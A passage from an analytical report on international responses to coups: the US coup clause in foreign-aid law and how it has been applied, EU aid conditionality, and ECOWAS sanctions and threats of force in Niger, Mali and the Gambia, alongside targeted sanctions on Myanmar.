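Congress first wrote the clause to deter military officers in El Salvador. The country had a coup in 1979 and then a civil war, and by 1984 Congress and the Reagan administration were fighting over how much aid to send. Under that year's aid law, the money would stop if a military coup deposed the Salvadoran president. In December 1985 Congress extended the rule to every country receiving aid under the act, and it has included a similar rule in the annual act since.

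Congress later amended the clause, mostly in response to cases in which officials had avoided applying it. After the 2009 coup in Honduras, it changed the clause's heading from "Military Coups" to "Coups d'État". For fiscal 2012, it extended the clause to coups in which the military plays "a decisive role", which made it harder to argue that civilian involvement exempted a coup from the law.

Congress loosened the clause for fiscal 2023 by adding a waiver. The secretary of state can now exempt a single programme by certifying, after consulting other agencies and the appropriations committees, that doing so is in the national security interest of the United States. Even with a waiver, the restriction on the country remains until the secretary certifies to Congress that a democratically elected government has taken office.

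Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell issued the first waiver on 7 August 2024, exempting a maritime security programme for Gabon (U.S. Department of State, 2024). At the time, Niger's junta was expelling US forces from their base there. Africa Confidential reported that Washington was also preparing to offer Gabon special forces training and $5 million for its transition, after Gabon's junta announced elections for August 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations records no other use of the waiver.

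The current version of Section 7008, in the *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), repeats the previous ban and waiver word for word. The act became law on 3 February 2026 and covered the year to 30 September. Congress has since passed a stopgap that funds the government until 11 December (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). A July draft of the stopgap (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) carried forward the State Department's part of the February act, and the House's bill for the coming year, *H.R. 8595* (2026), contains the ban again. The rule is therefore a precommitment that Congress has to renew every year. It has always done so, but a proposal to make the restriction permanent, introduced in the Congress of 2023–24, did not become law.

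### Who decides that a coup has happened

Section 7008 cuts off aid only after the State Department decides that the facts meet both tests. The word "coup" has no legal effect by itself, so officials can use it in public before the lawyers finish their review, though since the 2013 coup in Egypt they have usually been afraid to.

The law sets no deadline for the decision, and the time taken has varied widely. The department decided within a day of the takeover in Myanmar in 2021, but took about a month in Burkina Faso in 2022. The 2023 edition of the Congressional Research Service's brief dates the restrictions on Gabon and Niger to October 2023, more than a month after Gabon's coup. The Institute for Security Studies attributes the delay on Niger to the $100 million US drone base at Agadez. The decision on Myanmar was easier because the United States was giving its army almost nothing.

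Harrison describes the pressures behind these delays. Embassies, military commands and the White House dislike interrupting aid to a partner because they expect to lose influence, and lawyers advise their colleagues to avoid the word "coup" until they are sure of the facts. The Council on Foreign Relations also warns that declaring a coup too early can turn an unstable attempt into a completed coup, because it treats the elected leader as already gone. That risk justifies a delay of days, but probably not months.

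### Honduras in 2009

President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras wanted to hold a non-binding vote on 28 June 2009 about rewriting the constitution. Opponents suspected he aimed to abolish the one-term limit on presidents, and the courts ruled the vote illegal. At dawn on the day of the vote, soldiers seized Zelaya at home and flew him to Costa Rica. Congress then voted to remove him and swore in Roberto Micheletti, the president of Congress, as head of state.

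Foreign governments responded quickly and almost unanimously. On 4 July the OAS suspended Honduras, the first time it had used that power under its 2001 charter. No country recognised Micheletti's government. Zelaya tried to fly home on 5 July, but soldiers blocked the runway in the capital.

President Obama and the State Department's spokesman both called the events a coup. The department nevertheless concluded that this was a "coup d'état" but not a "military coup", because the legislature and judiciary had endorsed the army's actions. Its lawyers also relied on the clause's old heading. The argument was weak, since soldiers had put an elected president on a plane at gunpoint. The department then suspended aid anyway as a matter of policy, and in September it terminated about $30 million. Because the law had not required the cutoff, the department could restart programmes when it chose,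 without waiting to certify an elected government.

Óscar Arias, the president of Costa Rica, proposed that Zelaya return to office with reduced powers and finish his term, which ended in January 2010. Micheletti refused. In September Zelaya secretly returned to the country and took refuge in the Brazilian embassy. On 30 October the two sides signed a US-backed agreement that let the Honduran Congress decide whether to reinstate Zelaya but set no date for the vote. Within days, a senior US diplomat indicated that the United States would recognise the coming election even if Zelaya was not reinstated.

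That removed most of the pressure on Congress to restore Zelaya. Porfirio Lobo won the 29 November election, which had been scheduled before the coup. Three days later Congress voted 111 to 14 against restoring Zelaya, who left for the Dominican Republic the day Lobo took office. The OAS readmitted Honduras in June 2011, after a further agreement allowed Zelaya to come home without facing arrest.

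Outside pressure had about as good a chance of working in Honduras as it could have anywhere. The country was poor and depended heavily on the United States, no patron offered to replace the lost aid, and the whole region opposed the coup. But Micheletti had to hold out for only seven months and was not trying to stay longer. A scheduled election gave every foreign government a way to resume normal relations without insisting on Zelaya's return, and once they were willing to do so, the new rulers lost very little by waiting. The coup was not reversed, and an elected successor took over.

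### Egypt in 2013 and other avoided cases

On 3 July 2013 the Egyptian army, led by General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, deposed Mohamed Morsi, who had won the presidency a year earlier. The army suspended the constitution and installed an interim president. Large crowds had demanded that Morsi go, but his removal still plainly met both of the law's tests, because he was elected and the army removed him.

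Officials had read the clause narrowly for Honduras, and they went further with Egypt. The administration told Congress that no law obliged it to determine whether a coup had taken place, and it never made a determination. Egypt was receiving about $1.3 billion a year, nearly all of it military aid, and Washington valued Egypt's peace with Israel and control of the Suez Canal. In October 2013 the administration withheld some heavy weapons and cash, again as a matter of policy rather than legal obligation, and it released the weapons in 2015.

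Congress went along with this by making aid to Egypt available from fiscal 2014, with conditions, "notwithstanding" other laws. Egypt still receives the $1.3 billion. In October 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio waived a human rights condition to release $320 million of it, citing Egypt's help over the war with Iran (Price and Lee, 2026, *Rubio waives human rights restrictions to release $320 million in military aid*). Administrations of both parties have routinely waived that condition.

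The Congressional Research Service lists five other cases in which officials did not invoke the clause:

- Niger, 2010: the department noted that the ousted president had extended his own rule unlawfully, which suggested that he was no longer "duly elected". It suspended aid anyway.
- Burkina Faso, 2014: commanders pressed the president to resign during mass protests, and US officials called it a "popular uprising".
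- Zimbabwe, 2017: the department did not call the army's removal of Robert Mugabe a coup, and other laws already barred the aid in question.
- Algeria, 2019: the army chief called for the president's impeachment and the president resigned. US officials did not comment in public on whether this was a coup.
- Chad, 2021: US officials did not call the military council's takeover a coup.

Some of these decisions are defensible. Niger's president had outstayed his mandate, and Chad's had died in battle, so strictly speaking nobody deposed him. But officials resolved every doubt the same way, and they could have decided differently, as they did in Thailand in 2014.

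### Where the clause has applied and what followed

General Prayut Chan-ocha seized power in Thailand on 22 May 2014. Two weeks earlier a court had removed the elected prime minister, Yingluck Shinawatra, so the premier he deposed was a caretaker. The State Department applied the clause, although it could have argued that a caretaker was not "duly elected". It suspended some $4.7 million in security aid, a trivial sum for an economy of around $400 billion. The U.S. and Thai armies kept up their large annual exercise on a reduced scale. The junta postponed elections several times and finally held them in March 2019, under a constitution that let 250 senators chosen by the junta join in selecting the prime minister, and they selected Prayut. The State Department then certified that a democratically elected government had taken office and lifted the restriction.

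The table lists the six restrictions the United States has lifted in recent years. The first four entries come from an earlier Congressional Research Service edition (2022).

| Country | Coup | Elected government took office | Who led it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji | 2006 | 2014 | The coup leader, Frank Bainimarama |
| Madagascar | 2009 | 2014 | A former finance minister of the post-coup government |
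| Mali | 2012 | 2013 | Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta, whom soldiers overthrew in 2020 |
| Guinea-Bissau | 2012 | 2014 | José Mário Vaz, a former finance minister |
| Thailand | 2014 | 2019 | The coup leader, Prayut Chan-ocha |
| Gabon | 2023 | 2025 | The coup leader, Brice Oligui Nguema |

In half of these cases, the coup leader headed the elected government that satisfied US law. BSS/AFP's *US lifts Gabon sanctions after election* (2025) reported that Rubio issued the certification for Gabon within weeks of Nguema's inauguration. Section 7008 has no rule against coup leaders standing for office, while the African Union has one but does not enforce it. The law requires only that the secretary judge the government to be democratically elected, and it sets no standard for that judgment.

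In September 2025 the restriction still applied to Sudan (since 1989), Mali (2020), Myanmar and Guinea (2021), Burkina Faso (2022) and Niger (2023). It is now unclear whether it applies to Guinea. A later list by the Council on Foreign Relations omits Guinea, which would fit a certification after Mamadi Doumbouya's election in December 2025. The list also omits Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, where soldiers took power in late 2025.

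None of these twelve restrictions returned an ousted leader to office. At best they contributed to a transition, and the wait for an elected government ranged from about eighteen months in Mali to nearly eight years in Fiji. It is hard to tell from these cases alone how much the aid cuts contributed, although countries that depend heavily on aid have tended to hold elections sooner after a coup.

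The cases in which the United States applied the clause probably also understate what a large cutoff could do, because officials try hardest to avoid large cutoffs. Washington never applied the clause to Egypt, which had by far the most US aid to lose, but promptly applied it to Thailand and Myanmar, which had very little. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger are exceptions to this pattern, since all three were partners against jihadists and Washington did eventually restrict aid to them.

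### The European Union's version

The European Union (EU) made aid conditional by treaty. Its Cotonou Agreement of 2000 with African, Caribbean and Pacific states described human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law as essential elements of the partnership. Under Article 96, a party that believed another had violated them could call for consultations, which after a 2005 revision had to begin within 30 days and end within 120. If the consultations failed or the other side refused to attend, the party that had called for them could take "appropriate measures", with suspension of the agreement as a last resort. In urgent cases it could act at once. The Samoa Agreement, which the parties signed in November 2023 and have applied provisionally since January 2024, keeps the basic sequence of consultation followed by measures.

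The EU's procedure is closer to bargaining than to a cutoff. The EU does not have to act at all, can withhold some kinds of aid and continue others, and can release money in stages as a junta keeps its promises. US officials got similar freedom in Honduras only by denying that the law applied.

Fiji shows what the EU could get with that freedom. Commodore Bainimarama overthrew the elected prime minister in December 2006. In consultations the following April, the military government promised the EU to hold elections by early 2009. The EU withheld money meant for Fiji's sugar industry, which badly needed it because Europe was ending its long-standing guaranteed prices for Fijian sugar. The government missed that deadline, and in April 2009 the president abolished the constitution after a court ruled the government unlawful. Fiji did not hold elections until September 2014. Bainimarama won them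 easily, and the EU resumed normal cooperation. The United States had also cut aid to Fiji under the stricter rule of Section 7008, but the two kinds of conditionality together did not get the government to hold elections on time.

### Less aid to withhold

In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which had run most civilian aid. In March Rubio said that officials had cancelled 83% of its programmes. The legal penalty for a coup under Section 7008 is largely unchanged, because the clause mostly stops military aid, which the agency did not handle. Many of the agency's own programmes were also exempt or went through private groups.

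As US aid has shrunk, a junta that holds elections can expect less civilian aid in return, and there is less money for the election support that the clause deliberately exempts. Madagascar had received about $32 million in US aid, mostly for health, in the year before soldiers took over in October 2025 (Jimoh, *US Urges Madagascar to Uphold Constitutional Order*). In February 2026 the administration reportedly decided to end all humanitarian funding in seven African countries, including Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger (allAfrica 2026, citing an internal email obtained by *The Atlantic*). A government that has already lost its aid for unrelated reasons has little cause to fear losing it over a coup.

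The people who apply the law also have different priorities now. The Congressional Research Service's *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump Administration’s Foreign Policy* finds that the 2025 national security strategy appears to be the first since the Cold War without a goal of promoting democracy worldwide. In early 2026 the head of the State Department's Africa bureau, Nick Checker, visited all three Sahel juntas. He told Semafor that normal relations were "not an endorsement" of how the juntas came to power. The United States and Mali were also close to an intelligence-sharing deal. Section 7008 probably does not cover intelligence sharing, since it only limits how the government spends certain money. In August the Democratic congressman McGovern (2026) wrote to Rubio urging strict compliance with the coup restrictions in all three countries and asking for a public explanation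 of why the administration had lifted sanctions on three Malian officials linked to the Russian mercenary group Wagner.

### Automatic cutoffs or discretion

The argument for an automatic cutoff, as for any precommitted response, is that it prevents later bargaining. Once a coup has succeeded, the new rulers control things the donor wants, such as a base or a vote at the United Nations, and without a binding law the donor's officials could trade aid for them. Harrison also argues that long hesitation over whether to call an event a coup weakens the clause as a deterrent.

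The Council on Foreign Relations writes that researchers credit coup restrictions with periods of fewer coups. The timing does not clearly support this, since coup attempts in Africa did not fall until after 2000. If the 1985 rule deterred officers there, either the effect took more than a decade to appear or something else counteracted it.

Defenders of discretion reply that a rigid rule is a poor bargaining tool. Under Section 7008, a junta that frees prisoners or sets an election date gets nothing until an elected government is in office, whereas a donor with discretion can reward each step. A cutoff can also end cooperation against armed groups and drive the junta towards Russia or China, leaving the donor with no influence. Tandon (2026) describes worries of this kind behind the US return to the Sahel. Officials who consider the rule too damaging to apply are also tempted to deny the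 facts, as they did over Honduras.

The waiver was meant to give officials less reason to deny that a coup took place, since they can exempt important programmes. But the department can still put off a finding for as long as it likes. Harrison suggests that Congress could require a formal determination, and the Congressional Research Service raises the option of a deadline. Thirty days would be enough, because outsiders who reverse a coup usually do so within about a week. The department could stay quiet while a reversal was still possible, but would have to issue a finding afterwards. Under such a deadline, the administration would have had to tell Congress that Egypt's army had overthrown an elected president, and then argue openly for funding the army anyway. It might well have won, since Congress voted to continue the aid even without being asked to address the question.

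## Border closures and frozen accounts: Niger and other cases

Donors can withhold aid from a country, and its neighbours can also block its trade and freeze its own money. Niger was badly exposed to both of these measures by its neighbours. It is landlocked, and its two main suppliers are Benin and Nigeria, according to ISS Africa's *Transition in Niger*. It shares a currency, the CFA franc, and a central bank with seven other members of the West African Economic and Monetary Union (WAEMU). The government keeps its treasury account at that bank and borrows by selling bonds to investors across the union. If the bank freezes the account and the bond market closes, the government cannot spend its savings, repay its debts or borrow more.

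ECOWAS used all of these measures against Niger in July 2023, and threatened to use force as well.

### From the coup to the end of the sanctions

On 26 July 2023, soldiers of Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum, who had won election two years earlier. Their commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, took over as head of state and said he was saving the country from jihadist insurgents. The Nordic Africa Institute's *Ecowas' dilemma* (2024) mentions another possible motive, a rumour that Bazoum was about to replace Tchiani.

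The region's heads of state met in Abuja on 30 July. ECOWAS (2023) declared that Bazoum was still president, refused in advance to accept any resignation in his name, and gave the officers one week to reinstate him. If they did not, it would take "all measures necessary", possibly including force. The sanctions began the same day. Member states were to close their land and air borders with Niger, stop all trade and financial transactions, and freeze the assets of the state and its companies in central and commercial banks. Travel bans and asset freezes covered the officers, their families and any civilian who joined their government.

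WAEMU joined the sanctions. The trade ban extended to food, medicines and electricity, according to the World Bank's *Economic Update 2024 Niger* (2024), and Nigeria stopped supplying power on 31 July.

The one-week deadline passed on 6 August without military action. On 10 August ECOWAS (2023) ordered its standby force to deploy "to restore constitutional order". DW's *Niger* (2023) reported that the junta had just named a government of 21 ministers. The force never entered Niger, and in December ECOWAS set up a committee to negotiate a transition with the junta.

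On 24 February 2024, after nearly seven months, ECOWAS (2024) reopened the borders, ended the trade ban and released the state's assets. It noted "with regret" that Bazoum was still in detention and that the junta had no plan for a transition. ECOWAS had recognised only Bazoum's official acts in July 2023, but it now called him the "former President" and asked for a transition timetable. It had therefore stopped seeking a reversal of the coup and had not yet obtained anything in its place.

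ECOWAS Commission head Omar Touray told reporters that the decision was purely humanitarian and that some individual and political sanctions remained, according to DW. The timing suggests another motive, because Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso had announced four weeks earlier that they were leaving the bloc. JURIST's *ECOWAS lifts sanction on Niger to prevent its exit from the bloc* (2024) interpreted the move as an attempt to keep Niger in.

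### What the sanctions did to the economy

| Measure | Period | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported rice | The week after the coup | Price up 17% | World Bank |
| Millet, the main staple | End of August 2023 | 23% above the seasonal average, against 12% before the coup | World Bank |
| Food in Niamey's markets | Six months of sanctions | Prices up 75% on average | ISS Africa |
| Overall inflation | Second half of 2023 | 6.3% on average, against 1.2% in the first half | World Bank |
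| Electricity | From 31 July 2023 | Loss of imports that met 71% of consumption | World Bank |
| Government spending | 2023 | 15.9% of GDP, against about 26% in the original budget | World Bank |
| Missed payments to bondholders | To 19 February 2024 | 314 billion CFA francs ($512 million, or 3.1% of GDP) | World Bank |
| Economic growth | 2023 | 2.0%, against a forecast of 6.9% | World Bank |

Food prices cannot have risen 75% across the whole country, since overall inflation was 7.2% in December. The rise may have been larger in the capital if shoppers there bought more imported food than people elsewhere.

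The sanctions were only partly responsible for the figures in the table. Harvests of the main rain-fed cereals fell by 12% that year because of bad weather, pests and fighting. Donors also suspended aid after the coup, and the World Bank estimates that external financing worth 7.5% of GDP did not arrive. That loss alone would have forced deep budget cuts, even if ECOWAS had kept its borders with Niger open.

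The loss of electricity looked like the most dangerous effect of the sanctions. Around Niamey, local plants could produce about 169 of the 220 megawatts needed at the evening peak, and in the centre and east they could cover less than half. But Niger has its own oil and a refinery, so the state power company could generate more power from its diesel plants. It also opened a 50-megawatt solar plant. Blackouts became much less common after the first weeks. The replacement power cost more, and in a survey by the country's chamber of commerce, at least half the firms reported that their energy costs had risen by more than 20%.

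The freeze on the state's accounts had a similar result. The government told firms to pay taxes in cash and spent the money outside its normal accounting system. Almost 70% of firms in the survey reported heavier tax demands, including requests to pay in advance. The government made most of its cuts to investment and kept paying soldiers and civil servants, which is mainly what a coup leader needs to do.

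Creditors fared worse. Niger missed its bond payments because its account was frozen, and the World Bank attributes the arrears to the sanctions rather than to an inability to pay. In effect, the freeze let the junta postpone debts worth 3% of GDP while it kept collecting taxes. Niger's own banks held government bonds and bore some of the losses. Their cash holdings fell 52% during 2023, and they limited customers' daily withdrawals.

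One effect of the sanctions, weaker controls on public spending, outlasted them. On 23 February 2024, the day before ECOWAS lifted the sanctions, Tchiani's government exempted purchases for the armed forces and the presidential palace from the rules on public contracts and accounting. The junta had run the state's finances without those controls for seven months and evidently saw no reason to restore them all.

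### How the junta held on

ECOWAS meant its ultimatum to convince Tchiani that he was more likely to be removed by force, but letting the deadline pass without invading probably had the opposite effect. ECOWAS did not activate its troops until four days later. Nigeria would have had to provide much of the invading force, and its Senate had already urged President Bola Tinubu to pursue diplomacy.

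ECOWAS had asked the African Union to endorse its decisions, but on 14 August the AU's Peace and Security Council endorsed only some of them. The African Union (2023) suspended Niger and backed paragraph 10(k) of the July communiqué, which lists the sanctions, but it did not endorse paragraph 10(f), which threatens force. It only took note of the order to deploy and asked for a study of the likely consequences. It also wanted the sanctions applied gradually, although ECOWAS had announced them all with immediate effect two weeks earlier.

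Mali and Burkina Faso, both under military rule, had meanwhile said publicly that they would treat an intervention in Niger as a declaration of war against them. In September the three governments signed a mutual defence pact, the Alliance of Sahel States. Nigeria and its partners now had to plan for fighting three armies, although nobody knows how many soldiers Mali and Burkina Faso could have spared from their own wars.

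Mali and Burkina Faso also undermined the embargo. Both lifted their bans on exporting cereals, and soldiers from Burkina Faso and Niger escorted convoys of lorries along a road that traders had largely abandoned because of jihadist attacks. Of Niger's seven neighbours, only Nigeria and Benin closed their borders. Algeria went on supplying sugar, cooking oil and wheat products, and smugglers kept goods moving across the long Nigerian border.

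Niger withstood the sanctions mainly with help from poor neighbours and its own refinery, and Russia gave little direct help. In July 2023 ECOWAS counted both Russia and China among the governments that had condemned the coup. Russian military instructors first arrived in Niamey in April 2024, about seven weeks after the sanctions ended. Niger also borrowed $400 million from China that spring, at 7% interest and secured on future oil exports, but this came too late to help it through the sanctions. The prospect of Russian support may still have encouraged Tchiani to hold out, since Mali's junta had already replaced French troops with Russian fighters.

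ECOWAS also gave him little reason to leave. Its envoys included a former Nigerian head of state and the Sultan of Sokoto, but if any of them carried an offer of exile or amnesty, ECOWAS did not publish it. In its July communiqué, ECOWAS demanded Bazoum's return and promised to hold people accountable for violence. In the inequality, E was close to zero. Because ECOWAS had imposed its economic sanctions all at once, it also had little left to threaten except an invasion.

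### Hardship and support for the junta

Many writers on Niger argue that the sanctions strengthened the junta by rallying people behind it. Tchiani's government could blame ECOWAS for the whole rise in food prices, including the part caused by a bad harvest. The human rights federation FIDH warned on 4 August that civilians would suffer most (*Niger*, 2023). Two days later, when the ultimatum expired, the junta's supporters filled a stadium in Niamey. The government set up a "Solidarity Fund for Safeguarding the Homeland" to raise money at home.

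It is much less certain how far the sanctions *created* this support. The Nordic Africa Institute argues that ECOWAS misread the popular mood, and that many people in all three Sahel countries already welcomed the coups because elected governments and their foreign partners had failed to defeat the jihadists. If so, some of the people in the stadium would have backed Tchiani without the sanctions. The crowd is also poor evidence of wider public opinion because the government helped to assemble it.

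Traders lost a great deal of money and hotel bookings fell by nearly 85% between August and November, but no important part of the army or administration made the hoped-for switch to Bazoum's side.

### The American delay

The United States had about a thousand troops in Niger when the coup happened. It paused aid programmes worth nearly $200 million on 5 August 2023, but did not formally declare a coup until 10 October, 76 days after Bazoum's detention. The declaration turned the pause into a legal suspension under Section 7008. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a separate US aid agency, had also stopped work on a $302 million transport project, according to the State Department announcement carried by allAfrica.

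The delay was meant to protect operations against jihadists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. declares ouster of Niger's president a coup, suspends military aid* (2023). But the Pentagon had already suspended security cooperation and counterterrorism operations and gathered its forces at Niamey and Agadez, Lopez wrote in *U.S. Says July Ouster of Niger's Government Was a Coup*. By October the delay was preserving little more than access to those two bases.

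The US delay in finding that a coup had taken place did not preserve its access to the bases for long. In March 2024 the junta cancelled the agreement that allowed US troops into the country, and they left both bases that summer. French troops had gone by the end of 2023. The delay did not necessarily cause the loss of the bases, since an earlier finding might only have brought the expulsion forward, but Tchiani could see from it how much the Americans wanted to stay.

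### Niger since the sanctions ended

Niger's economy recovered quickly. It grew by 8.4% in 2024, mainly because of oil exports and a good harvest, according to the World Bank's *Niger economy rebounds in 2024 thanks to large scale oil exports* (2025). The government settled most of its arrears within a few months and was selling bonds on the regional market again by late April.

Niger has not held elections since. In March 2025 Tchiani became president for a transition lasting until at least 2030, and his government dissolved the political parties. Ben Hammou, in allAfrica's *Niger* (2026), notes that the war has meanwhile worsened. Nearly 2,000 civilians and soldiers died in 2025, and attacks reached Niamey in January and June 2026.

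The most serious threat to the junta was the mutiny led by frontline troops on 29 August 2026. Shortly after midnight, soldiers at Base 101, the air base at Niamey's airport, took some of their comrades hostage and fired on nearby sites. Fighting spread to the area around the presidential palace. On 30 August the army announced that it had retaken the base, according to Reuters' *Niger says it regains control of airbase after soldiers mutiny* (2026). State television showed dozens of captured or dead soldiers.

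Russian troops seem to have been decisive in defeating the mutiny. The mutineers held the air base for hours, until Russia's Africa Corps attacked with ground forces and air support. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026) puts the corps at only 200 to 300 people in Niger, but its headquarters are at the same airport, so it could join the battle at once. Russian officials had an interest in claiming credit, but several independent analysts gave much the same account. Niger's treaty allies were less visible, and allAfrica's *Afrique de l'Ouest* (2026) questions whether the Alliance of Sahel States can provide a real collective defence.

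It is still unclear whether the mutineers meant to take power. Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) describes an armed mutiny against strategic sites but found no public proof in the first days of an organised plan to seize the state. There is no sign that the soldiers wanted Bazoum back. The government nevertheless arrested Kalla Moutari, a former minister from his party, three days later. Radio France Internationale reported in allAfrica's *Niger* (2026) that the gendarmerie was still holding Moutari in early November and that he had not seen a judge.

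Bazoum was still a prisoner in Niamey in July 2026, when his lawyers demanded his release, according to Cridem's *Niger : les avocats du président déchu Bazoum réclament sa libération immédiate*. The latest sign of his position, the headline of PlaneteAfrique's September article *Le piège Bazoum*, calls him the man the junta can neither try nor free. His five-year term would have ended in April 2026, so freeing him now would end an injustice but leave him no term to resume.

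### Mali in 2022

Eighteen months before the coup in Niger, ECOWAS had imposed much the same sanctions on Mali with the more modest aim of getting earlier elections. Colonel Goïta's junta had promised elections for February 2022, then proposed delaying them by up to five years. On 9 January 2022 ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Mali, halted most trade and froze the state's assets at the shared central bank. It exempted basic foods, medicines, fuel and electricity, which made the embargo milder than the later one on Niger. Mali still defaulted on more than $300 million of debt, and within days of the sanctions the junta drew large crowds to a protest in Bamako.

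This time the junta made a concession to ECOWAS, agreeing to hold a presidential election in February 2024 and leave power that March. ECOWAS lifted the economic sanctions on 3 July 2022. In September 2023 the junta postponed the election, citing technical reasons, and it has not held one since. In July 2025 Goïta received a renewable five-year term without an election.

The embargo worked for a while, judged by what ECOWAS wanted in January 2022, because it cut the proposed delay from five years to about two. ECOWAS's mistake was to lift nearly all the economic sanctions in return for a promise whose main test was nineteen months away. Restoring them would have required a new decision by the heads of state, who by September 2023 were already struggling with Niger. The junta announced the postponement nine days after Mali signed the Sahel defence pact, when it had less to fear from ECOWAS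 than at any time since the embargo.

Releasing the frozen money in stages, as Mali registered voters and set up polling stations, would have kept some pressure on the junta until the vote. It would also have prolonged the harm to ordinary Malians, and the junta could still have stopped the preparations at any stage. But ECOWAS would have found out sooner that the junta would not keep its promise.

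### Targeted sanctions on Myanmar's generals

Sanctions on Myanmar tested the opposite approach. On 1 February 2021 the army arrested Aung San Suu Kyi, whose party had just won a second landslide, and took power. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada banned the leading generals from travelling, froze their assets and blacklisted the two conglomerates through which the army runs much of its business. The United States also blocked about $1 billion that Myanmar's government held there, the nearest equivalent to the freeze on Niger's accounts.

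Myanmar's generals had lived under American sanctions for most of the two decades before 2016, and few of them kept much money in the West. Their main source of foreign currency was natural gas, sold mainly to Thailand and China. The EU sanctioned the state oil and gas company in 2022, but the United States didn't restrict financial services to it until late 2023.

Myanmar's army also kept buying arms. In 2023 Tom Andrews, the UN special rapporteur on Myanmar, traced about $1 billion in weapons and military supplies that it had received since the coup, mostly from Russia, China and companies in Singapore. Singapore's government then investigated, and shipments from there fell by about 90% within a year, while purchases through Thailand roughly doubled. The increase through Thailand was smaller than the drop from Singapore, so pressure on suppliers did reduce the army's supplies, but only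 where the supplying country's government chose to act.

Suu Kyi's government has not returned to power in Myanmar. The army dissolved her party and, from December 2025, held elections without it. Armed resistance has taken large parts of the country from the generals and has weakened them far more than the asset freezes have. Targeted sanctions did less damage to people who had no part in the coup than the embargo on Niger did, but they were no better at reversing it.

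### The departure of three members

On 28 January 2024, with the sanctions on Niger still in force, Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso announced that they were leaving ECOWAS immediately. DW's *Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger quit ECOWAS* (2024) reported their complaint that the bloc had abandoned its founders' ideals. They also accused it of serving foreign powers. ECOWAS's treaty requires a year's notice, so the departure took effect on 29 January 2025.

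ECOWAS fell from fifteen members to twelve when Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left. It lost more than half of its territory, 17% of its population and, depending on the estimate, 7% to 10% of its economy. In February 2024 it had warned that the exit would disrupt intelligence sharing on jihadists and could halt regional projects worth more than $500 million. Human Rights Watch warned that the exit would also make it harder for victims of abuses in the three countries to obtain justice, according to JURIST's *Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger leave ECOWAS, sparking justice concerns*. ECOWAS's court had ordered Bazoum's release in December 2023, but Tchiani ignored the order.

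Sanctions were only one reason the three juntas left ECOWAS. The bloc had lifted its embargo on Mali eighteen months before the announcement and never imposed one on Burkina Faso. All three juntas also stood to gain from escaping its demands for elections, a point ISS Africa made about Niger within weeks of the announcement. Still, the embargo on Niger and the threat of invasion gave them a common grievance and a reason to sign a defence pact, which led to their joint exit. In April 2024 the Nordic Africa Institute thought the three would probably stay in the long run, but they left even though ECOWAS had lifted the sanctions.

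The three countries lost fairly little by leaving. On the day the exit took effect, ECOWAS (2025) told its members to keep admitting the three countries' citizens without visas and their goods on the old terms, until further notice. It had good reason to, since about 3 million people from those countries live elsewhere in the region and send money home. But any junta still in the bloc can see that it might leave and keep most of the benefits of membership.

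ECOWAS can no longer suspend the three countries, and its demands for elections now come from an organisation to which they do not belong. Their neighbours could still use one powerful instrument, a second freeze of the three states' treasury accounts. This would be technically possible because, as of mid-2024, all three were still in WAEMU and held those accounts at its shared central bank, and leaving ECOWAS did not change that. However, a second freeze would also give the three governments a strong reason to create their own currency.

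### More time or real force

Defenders of sanctions can argue, with some justification, that Niger was not a fair test because ECOWAS lifted its sanctions too soon. Niger's missed bond payments grew by 47 billion CFA francs between the end of December 2023 and 19 February 2024, and the banks were short of cash. The border closures had also delayed Niger's new oil pipeline by holding up equipment in Benin. The pipeline ends at a port in Benin, so a longer embargo could have blocked the oil exports that drove the 2024 recovery.

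The later dispute over that pipeline suggests that more time would not have been enough. After the sanctions ended, Niger kept its side of the border with Benin closed, and Benin responded by stopping ships from loading Nigerien crude until the border reopened. Instead of reopening it, the junta shut the pipeline in June 2024, giving up its most promising source of revenue, at least for a time. A government willing to lose that revenue over a border crossing probably would not have handed over the presidency to secure it.

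The inequality supports the other reply, that sanctions needed a credible threat of force behind them. Timing would have been critical, because troops massed on the border before 6 August would have faced officers who had held power for less than two weeks, whereas an order on 10 August gave those officers more time to prepare.

But ECOWAS did not have such a force ready. In February 2024, six months after ordering it into Niger, the heads of state were still asking their ministers how to pay for and equip a standby force. The officers also held Bazoum and his family, and an assault might have killed them. A well-prepared army might have frightened Tchiani into leaving, as West African troops had helped to do with the president of the Gambia in 2017. ECOWAS would have done better not to set a deadline it had no army to enforce.

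## Armed force in the Gambia, 2016 to 2017

ECOWAS threatened to use force against President Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia six and a half years before it made a similar threat against Niger. It had no army ready to invade Niger, but it had about 7,000 soldiers at the Gambian border, and Jammeh gave up power and left the country.

Jammeh seized power in a coup in 1994 as a young officer, then won four elections, most of them neither free nor fair. In December 2016 he lost the fifth and refused to leave office. His refusal was an unconstitutional change of government under the African Union's rules, though not a coup as defined earlier.

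### From the election to the deadline

Few people expected Jammeh to lose. Hartmann (2017), in *ECOWAS and the Restoration of Democracy in The Gambia*, writes that the main opposition leader, Ousainou Darboe, was in prison for joining a demonstration. The government refused to admit ECOWAS observers and shut down the internet on election day, 1 December. Darboe's replacement, the businessman Adama Barrow, still won with 43.3% of the vote to Jammeh's 39.6%. On 2 December Jammeh conceded on television, congratulated Barrow and said he would return to his farm.

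Jammeh changed his mind within a week. On 5 December the electoral commission corrected its count, which lowered all three candidates' totals but left Barrow the winner. Two days later the *Guardian* published an interview with Fatoumata Jallow-Tambajang, a leading figure in Barrow's coalition, who said the new government would stop Jammeh from leaving the country and prosecute him within a year. On 9 December Jammeh rejected the result and demanded a new election. He cited the counting errors, but according to Hartmann many observers thought the threat of prosecution was the real reason.

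Troops appeared on the streets of the capital, Banjul, the next day. On 13 December they occupied the electoral commission's offices. Four West African presidents, led by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, flew in the same day with the UN's envoy to the region, Mohammed Ibn Chambas, but failed to change Jammeh's mind.

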